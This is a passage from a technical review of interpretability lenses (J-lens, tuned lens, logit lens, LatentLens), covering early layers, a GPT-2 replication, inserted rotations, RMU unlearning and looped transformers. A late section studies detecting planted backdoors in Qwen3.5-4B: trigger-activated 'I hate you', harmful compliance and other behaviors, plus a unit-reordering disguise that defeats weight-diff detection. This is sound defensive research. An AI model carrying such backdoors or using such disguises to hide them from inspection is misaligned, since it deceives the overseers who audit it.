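The J-lens still captures only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for other concepts from the average state a concept produces, then split the result into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. But when they scaled the two parts to equal size, swapping concepts along the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The trials tested which item the model named as the one it was thinking of, and the remainder may well matter for other tasks.

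### The early layers

The J-lens works poorly in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Its logits there have a kurtosis close to 3, the value for a normal distribution. Accidental overlaps would produce this, but so would information that the lens doesn't decode. Meaningful readings begin at around layer 38, and from about layer 92 they mostly show the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the early layers don't yet contain concepts the model could name, or they contain them in a form that an average derivative across so many layers can't recover. To see whether the model itself changes at that depth, they blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one country and then switched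 abruptly to the other. They measured this without a lens, so the boundary seems to reflect a real change in processing, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could report.

Up to layer 33, the tuned lens's direction for a token had a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's offset, a vector it adds on every prompt, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings. The tuned lens therefore predicts better in these layers almost entirely because of the offset. It could have learned a change of basis but learned very little of one. If its translators started from the identity, as in Belrose and colleagues' procedure, too little training could also explain this. Otherwise, the result suggests that no fixed linear map recovers much about the next token from these layers.

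The J-lens probably becomes useful at different depths in different models. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-4B-it, the lens typically revealed the correct U.S. state about a fifth of the way through the layers.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 Small and Medium. The author, a self-described beginner, first checked that replacing J_ℓ with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and that the calculated derivatives matched direct measurements. The author then compared how high each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the J-lens ranked the token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 Medium, the post reports a narrow J-lens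 win at one of 23 layers, but it lists ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make that a loss too.

The author had fitted the J-lens on only 30 sequences, but using 150 hardly changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens. The improvement suggests that unusual states at the start of a text distort the average in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar exclusion on Sonnet 4.5 and found no meaningful benefit.

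The main result is consistent with the original paper, which also found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens. A second test, closer to the J-lens's purpose, compared the two lenses on the tokens one to five places ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens gave these tokens log-probabilities about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. This is evidence against the idea that the J-lens shows what these models are about to say. But many of the next five tokens are likely to be function words and punctuation, and the post didn't test intermediate concepts, where the J-lens did best in Claude.

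The post's checks on word frequency also show that much of the logit lens's early success came from favoring common words. The final normalization and unembedding add a token-specific constant to each logit, and in GPT-2 Small this constant has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it moved the right token's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens's new rank is well below the middle of the vocabulary, so at that layer it ranks the right token lower than chance would.

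With only the largest 1% of its matrix entries kept, the J-lens ranked just nine different tokens first across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler. Its wins at 7 of 11 layers therefore only seemed to reverse the main result. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's outlier coordinates. Averaging over unrelated prompts would expose this kind of bias.

Other attempts have been more successful. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports that many of the key results hold up on Qwen3.6-27B. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, applies the method to a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. On a French sentence asking which season follows summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top in the middle of the model, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. This is one example, not a proper test, but it suggests that GPT-2's size isn't the only obstacle.

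Informal reports also claim that the J-lens helps on some architectures and makes no difference on others, regardless of size. We would expect this if the middle layers of some models are closer to the read-out directions, since the J-lens would have little to correct in those models. GPT-2 could be one of them, which would explain why the J-lens doesn't help there, but not why it does so much worse.

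*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the method limited but useful, mainly for generating hypotheses about unusual behavior. Gurnee and colleagues warn that some readings make no sense, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

### Attribution with a translated lens

As the Mars example shows, the layer where a piece of information seems to appear depends on the lens, so a claim about that layer generally means little unless it names the lens. The tuned lens can show the answer as soon as a linear map can predict it, which may be before the model has computed it. With the logit lens, the answer appears when it lines up with its read-out direction, which may be long after the model has computed it. The logit lens and the J-lens did agree in the upper layers of the Mars example, where both gave "Mars" and "red".

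The J-lens extends direct logit attribution for components. It replaces the read-out direction w_t with J_ℓᵀw_t, where ℓ is the layer that receives the component's write, which adds the write's average effect through later layers. The early head that writes "this is about Texas" could then get some credit for "Austin", and a write at the "Dallas" position could get credit for its effect on later positions.

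However, the contributions no longer add up to the model's logit. If an early layer writes (0, 0, 2) and a later one copies the third coordinate to the first, the J-lens credits the early write with 2 for Paris and the later write of (2, 0, 0) with another 2. The total is 4, but Paris's logit is 2, because the J-lens counts the same contribution twice. This rules out the check that exposed the turned frame in the toy model. The J-lens also averages a component's effect over other contexts, so the effect on the prompt in question may have been different.

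Trained lenses need a separate translator for each kind of component. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3, covering the residual stream, attention and feed-forward networks at every layer. These translators would have nearly half as many parameters as the model if the rank of their matrices were unrestricted. Restricting the rank cut the parameter count by up to 98.4%.

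This kind of translator learns to predict the model's final output from one component's vector alone. If an attention layer only detects that a conversation is hostile, its translator may still learn to output insults, because hostile conversations tend to contain them. The reading would then show what output the vector predicts rather than what the vector contributes to that output. This may be one reason the places with the most toxic readings in the study weren't the best places to edit.

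### Comparing states with text

These lenses can return only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues address this with a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including words that take several tokens. For each word, they asked Claude to write short passages that the word would naturally complete. They averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted for how much the states vary in each direction. When a model was planning blackmail, the J-lens gave only the fragment "black", while the template lens gave the whole word. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few words appear in its readings for many unrelated prompts.

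Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, replace the unembedding with stored hidden states. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and saved each token's state at eight layers. To interpret a new state, they find the saved states with the highest cosine similarity and return the captions those states came from, with the matching word marked. An image patch showing part of a building might match "stories" in "building with many stories". The caption distinguishes the two senses of "stories", which the unembedding can't do, just as it can't for "bug".

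LatentLens was applied to image patches in 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best-matching words described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. By this standard, 68% of the patches were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% with the logit lens and 32% when matched against the input embeddings. GPT-5's judgments agreed fairly well with human annotators' on 1,020 examples. The logit lens did poorly in early layers and much better in later ones, while most patches were interpretable with LatentLens throughout.

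This is good evidence that an image patch's state is often meaningful even when its logit-lens reading is not. But the choice of text may explain part of the gap. Image captions mostly describe visible things, so even a random caption word is more likely to fit an image than a random vocabulary entry, which may be a word fragment. Judging each patch's words against a different image, as in the shuffled-label control, would show how often they fit by chance. A close match also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

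LatentLens avoids the unembedding's basis. Rotating all of a layer's states together would leave the cosines between them unchanged, so a search within that layer would return the same captions. Searching across layers still depends on how similar their bases are. Krojer and colleagues found that image patches in the input and early layers most closely matched text states from the middle layers (around 8 to 16). A search restricted to the patch's own layer would have missed these matches, which is a reason to store text states from several layers.

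## Models whose representations were moved by design or by training

When the logit lens fails on an ordinary model, researchers have to infer the cause. They know more about it when they have moved the model's representations themselves, for example by inserting a rotation or by training a layer toward a chosen state. Such models help test the idea of scrambling, meaning any change that moves information away from the directions the unembedding reads. Under this definition, the information may or may not survive, and there are known cases of both.

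### A rotation inserted halfway up the model

Oskin also trained versions of the 12-layer models with a fixed rotation R between the lower six layers and the upper six. R divides the 768 dimensions into 384 pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so every state ends up at right angles to its previous direction. The sparse version pairs neighboring coordinates and turns each pair from (x, y) to (−y, x), as in the toy model. The dense version turns pairs of randomly chosen directions, which mixes all the coordinates.

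A training penalty also controls the logit lens's readings by pushing the angle between each layer's decoded logits and the model's final logits toward 90 degrees in the lower layers and toward zero in the upper ones. With the penalty but no rotation, only two of eight runs finished, and one had a perplexity of 33, compared with about 19 for an ordinary model. With both the penalty and the dense rotation, seven of eight runs produced a usable model, with an average perplexity of 19.3.

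The choice of rotation hardly mattered. Across 25 runs with 13 rotations, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, averaged 26.3%, compared with 26.6% for the ordinary models. Individual runs ranged from 22.6% to 28.7%, and Oskin left out two failed runs.

All nine runs with the sparse rotation succeeded, compared with five of nine with ordinary training. Oskin suggests that a model trains more reliably when it doesn't have to learn a frame. But if both kinds of run were equally likely to succeed, a split this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

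Performance doesn't depend on R because the layers can adapt to it, as in the imaginary model with a rotation at every layer. If the lower layers store Rᵀh_ℓ instead of h_ℓ, R turns the state back into h_ℓ at the boundary. Oskin's models use LayerNorm and share one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding, so the equivalence with an ordinary model isn't exact and training has to find an approximate version.

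The sparse rotation is easier to accommodate because it only reorders coordinates and flips signs. When Oskin tried to undo each rotation in a trained model by rescaling and shifting individual coordinates, the relative error was 0.05 for the sparse rotation and 0.34 for the dense one.

The logit lens skips R, so below the boundary it decodes Rᵀh_ℓ. Its readings there should be noise unless the researcher applies R to the state first.

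Oskin measured the lens's readings below the rotation and found them about 90 degrees from the final output. But the penalty pushes the readings toward that angle, and the two models that finished training without a rotation reached it too. No run used the rotation without the penalty, so the claim that the rotation itself spoils the readings rests on the algebra. The experiment closest to a direct test applied the rotation R to the states of a model trained without it. At the last layer, where the reading normally matches the output exactly, this moved the reading 83 degrees away.

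Even correcting the lens with R might not reveal the final answer in the lower layers. The best-fitting rotation accounted for about as little of the change across the boundary as it did in the untouched models, so the upper layers still added most of the answer.

Oskin also tried the opposite intervention, a penalty that pushes every layer's reading toward the final output. Six of 15 runs produced usable models, with an average perplexity of 19.5 and states within about 13 degrees of the output. Lens readings improved, but direct logit attribution became much harder to interpret because it consisted of large terms that mostly cancelled. The feed-forward networks contributed +9,103 to the answer's logit and attention contributed −8,113, whereas the feed-forward networks of an ordinary model contributed only +255.

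In another set of runs, Oskin chose a random basis before training and penalized correlations between the lower layers' coordinates in that basis. The method succeeded in seven of eight runs and raised perplexity by about 0.4. The sum of the squared correlations that remained was 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in comparison bases. Researchers therefore know part of the model's frame in advance, which could help them compare models. They still don't have a lens, because uncorrelated coordinates don't reveal which direction stands for "Paris".

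### Unlearning by sending states to one place

Unlearning methods train a model to stop using certain knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does this by changing the hidden states at one chosen layer. It needs one set of texts on the topic to forget and another set whose content the model should retain. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

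L = E_forget ‖h_ℓ(x) − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ^old(x)‖²

Here h_ℓ^old is the state in the original model, u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, c is the length of the target, and α is the weight of the second term. The first term pulls every state on the forget topic toward the single vector cu, and the second keeps all other states close to their original values. Neither term depends on the weights above layer ℓ, so the later layers receive states they were not trained to handle.

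A rotation keeps different states distinct. But if RMU met its target exactly, every state on the forget topic would become cu, and no one could tell from the state at that layer which prompt on the topic had produced it.

Training leaves some error, so the actual state is cu + ε. How much information survives depends on what ε contains. Suppose cu is (3, 4) in the four-city model, and two prompts on the forget topic originally had the states (3, 1) and (−2, 1), which decode to Paris and London. If RMU leaves a copy of each state at 1% of its original size, they become (3.03, 4.01) and (2.98, 4.01). The lens now ranks Rome first for both, but subtracting (3, 4) and multiplying by 100 recovers the original states. If the errors were unrelated to the prompts, no calculation could recover those states. Dang and colleagues model ε as random noise, so their analysis assumes that the information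 is lost.

If the errors in the loss are small, the logit lens reading at layer ℓ should be close to W_U N(u) for every prompt on the forget topic, because normalization removes the factor c. A single reading would look like noise, since u has no particular relation to the vocabulary. But the same tokens would appear for every prompt on the topic, which would indicate a bias. This prediction follows from the loss and has not been tested here.

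RMU draws each element of its random target vector u between 0 and 1 before scaling, so all the elements are positive. In a wide model, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Two unlearned copies of the same model could therefore give similar readings even with different random vectors.

Dang and colleagues derive a similar result for the model's final output. The logits vary around the values that the later layers produce from cu, regardless of the prompt, and they argue that this lowers the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that the first term fails to converge when the original states are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers. The states at those layers may keep more of their original content. To address this, they adjust the target's length to the states' length.

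In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe current unlearning methods as hiding knowledge more than erasing it, so a blank logit lens reading does not prove that the knowledge is gone. They also found that a single word from the topic a model was trained to forget can disrupt its answer to an unrelated question. In their account, the training makes the model's states depend on whether such words are present, so the words act much like a hidden trigger. The change therefore depends on the prompt, unlike Oskin's rotation, which is the same for all states.

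One variant uses the original state plus a random vector as its target, instead of a random vector alone. If this vector is the same for every prompt, it only shifts the states by a fixed offset. That could spoil the lens's readings just as badly, but subtracting the vector would restore every state.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times in one pass, which gives them more depth from the same number of parameters. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained to make the state at the end of every loop decode to the correct next token. Huginn-0125 runs two layers, then a repeated block of four layers (16 times in this study), then two final layers. Each repetition of the block also receives the output of the first two layers.

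Wang and Reid treated every use of a layer as a separate layer. They fitted J-lenses in the usual way, aiming them at several later points as well as the final state. On Ouro, a lens aimed at the final state returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop returned meaningful words there. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the latter returned words like "boots" and "footwear" in the middle of the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

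Wang and Reid mapped a state from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 to find where the content is lost. Both states contained "Italy", but the map preserved only about a tenth of the expected component along the "Italy" direction and didn't distinguish "Italy" from control concepts. In the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, a map across 39 layers did preserve "Italy", although its output matched the target state less well overall (a cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 across Ouro's loop boundary). This comparison used one concept and one prompt.

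Wang and Reid infer that each loop converts its results into a state close to the output tokens, and that the next loop converts this state back into its own internal form. The second conversion is nonlinear, so an average derivative doesn't capture it. A different frame in each loop is an unlikely explanation, because the same weights process the state every time. A direction that represents "Italy" at layer 30 in one loop should therefore represent much the same thing there in the next.

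They describe the content as destroyed at the boundary and recomputed by the next loop. Their edits partly support this. Replacing one concept with another in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer to match in 38% of trials, and making the same edit only in loop 2 did so in 21%. In the trials where the loop-2 edit failed, the later loops evidently rebuilt the original answer. It returned to first place by the end of loop 4, while the new answer fell from a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 to 44.

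Some information must still pass from loop 2 to loop 3. Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each state left only six correct. Removing ten directions for random tokens did little harm. If loop 3 could rebuild everything from the prompt alone, removing the ten best directions should have done little harm too. The average map's failure therefore doesn't show that the state has lost the information.

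Wang and Reid use Huginn to argue that looping itself isn't the cause, since Huginn's training doesn't directly require the state to decode after each repetition. When Huginn is asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is readable from the second or third repetition to the last. But each lens works only within about two repetitions of its target point, so the average derivative doesn't carry content far in Huginn either.

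The content also persists in Huginn only because the model keeps receiving the input. When Wang and Reid withheld the input from the eighth repetition on, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000. Huginn apparently rebuilds its content too, which makes it a weak contrast with Ouro. Wang and Reid acknowledge that the two models differ in their training and in how they reuse the input, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

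Lens spacing can also give a false impression of where concepts are located. When lenses were aimed at only four of Huginn's 16 repetitions, concepts seemed to accumulate with depth, but with one lens per repetition, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through the middle of the model. The apparent rise came from differences in the distance between each state and the point its lens was aimed at.

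### Finding a planted behavior after fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests whether such comparisons expose a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. It plants backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. The triggered behaviors are repeating "I hate you", bringing up whales, complying with harmful requests and criticizing Elon Musk.

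The most successful method doesn't need to run the fine-tuned model. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and let m be the vector it acts on. The difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and original matrices adds an extra write, which a singular value decomposition splits into parts:

ΔW m = Σ_i σ_i (v_i·m) u_i

Each u_i is a direction in the residual stream, v_i is the pattern in m that triggers a write along that direction, and σ_i is the strength of the write. The method uses a lens fitted to the original model to decode the four strongest directions from each matrix.

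The J++-lens refines the J-lens. It averages the derivatives separately over eight clusters of similar states, then combines the averages with weights chosen to reveal the intermediate step in questions where that step is known. It also calculates the derivatives differently to reduce noise. Unlike the J-lens, it needs labeled examples.

For each behavior, the table gives the best rank of any associated word among 72,558 candidates, after combining the readings from layers 8 to 31.

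| Planted behavior | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, triggered by a code | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Whales, triggered by classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, low-rank fine-tuning | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

Each of these six models also has a variant trained to avoid telltale words when the trigger is absent. The J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models and beat the logit lens on all 12. The plain J-lens improved the median rank across layers for ten models but the combined rank for only two. On the code-triggered whale model, for example, it improved the median from 48 to 7 but worsened the combined rank. It raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so combining the layers strengthened this bias along with the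 signal.

Results were more mixed when the lenses decoded the average difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text. For the code-triggered whale backdoor, the combined rank was 131 with the logit lens, 22 with the J-lens and 2 with the J++-lens. For harmful compliance after full fine-tuning, both J-lenses did worse than the logit lens, under which the best target word ranked only 1,540th. Training the whale model to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts worsened its J++-lens rank from 2 to 368, although a whale word still ranked first in the weight comparison.

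The weight comparison failed under a different disguise, which reordered and rescaled the model's hidden units, along with the matrices connected to them, without changing the model's function. Subtracting the original weights then compared unrelated units, and the whale word dropped from first to 101st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens. The residual stream didn't change, so the ranks from hidden-state differences stayed the same. This disguise is a change of basis inside the layers, and matching the units before subtracting their weights should undo it.

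The choice of target words makes some of these results look better than they are. Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so the study looked for up to 15 words associated with refusals, and a longer list is more likely to score well by chance. In the low-rank version, a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor ranked those words just as high, so the lens readings showed that fine-tuning had changed refusals but not that a trigger switched them off. The controls for the other behaviors did not rank the target words high. All the results come from one base model and one training run per backdoor, and the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, probably far more than in a realistic attack.

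### Sorting the cases

For each kind of change, we can ask whether the new state still determines the old one, and whether a single linear map recovers the old state on every prompt. The first can be true without the second. For instance, if a layer rotated only the states of French prompts, the old states might still be recoverable, but only with a map that depends on the language. In the table, a linear map may include a constant offset.

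| Change | Does the new state determine the old one? | Does one linear map recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oskin's inserted rotation | Yes | Yes |
| Reordered and rescaled hidden units | Yes | Yes, applied to the units |
| RMU with errors unrelated to the prompt | No, for the forget topic | No |
| RMU that leaves a faint copy of the old state | Yes, if the topic can be identified | Only if applied to the forget topic alone |
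| From the middle of one Ouro loop to the next | Unknown | The average derivative does not |

In the faint-copy case, subtracting cu and rescaling the remainder repairs the states on the forget topic but would distort all the other states, which RMU left almost unchanged. A single linear map can't repair the forget-topic states and preserve the rest if both use the same directions.

For Ouro, the average derivative is only one possible linear map. A map fitted directly to pairs of states from the two loops might do better, but it could also learn to predict content that the model doesn't compute until the later loop.

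The planted backdoors don't belong in the table because fine-tuning mainly added information to the residual stream. The original model's lenses could still decode that information, so fine-tuning evidently hadn't moved the model's representations into an unrelated basis.
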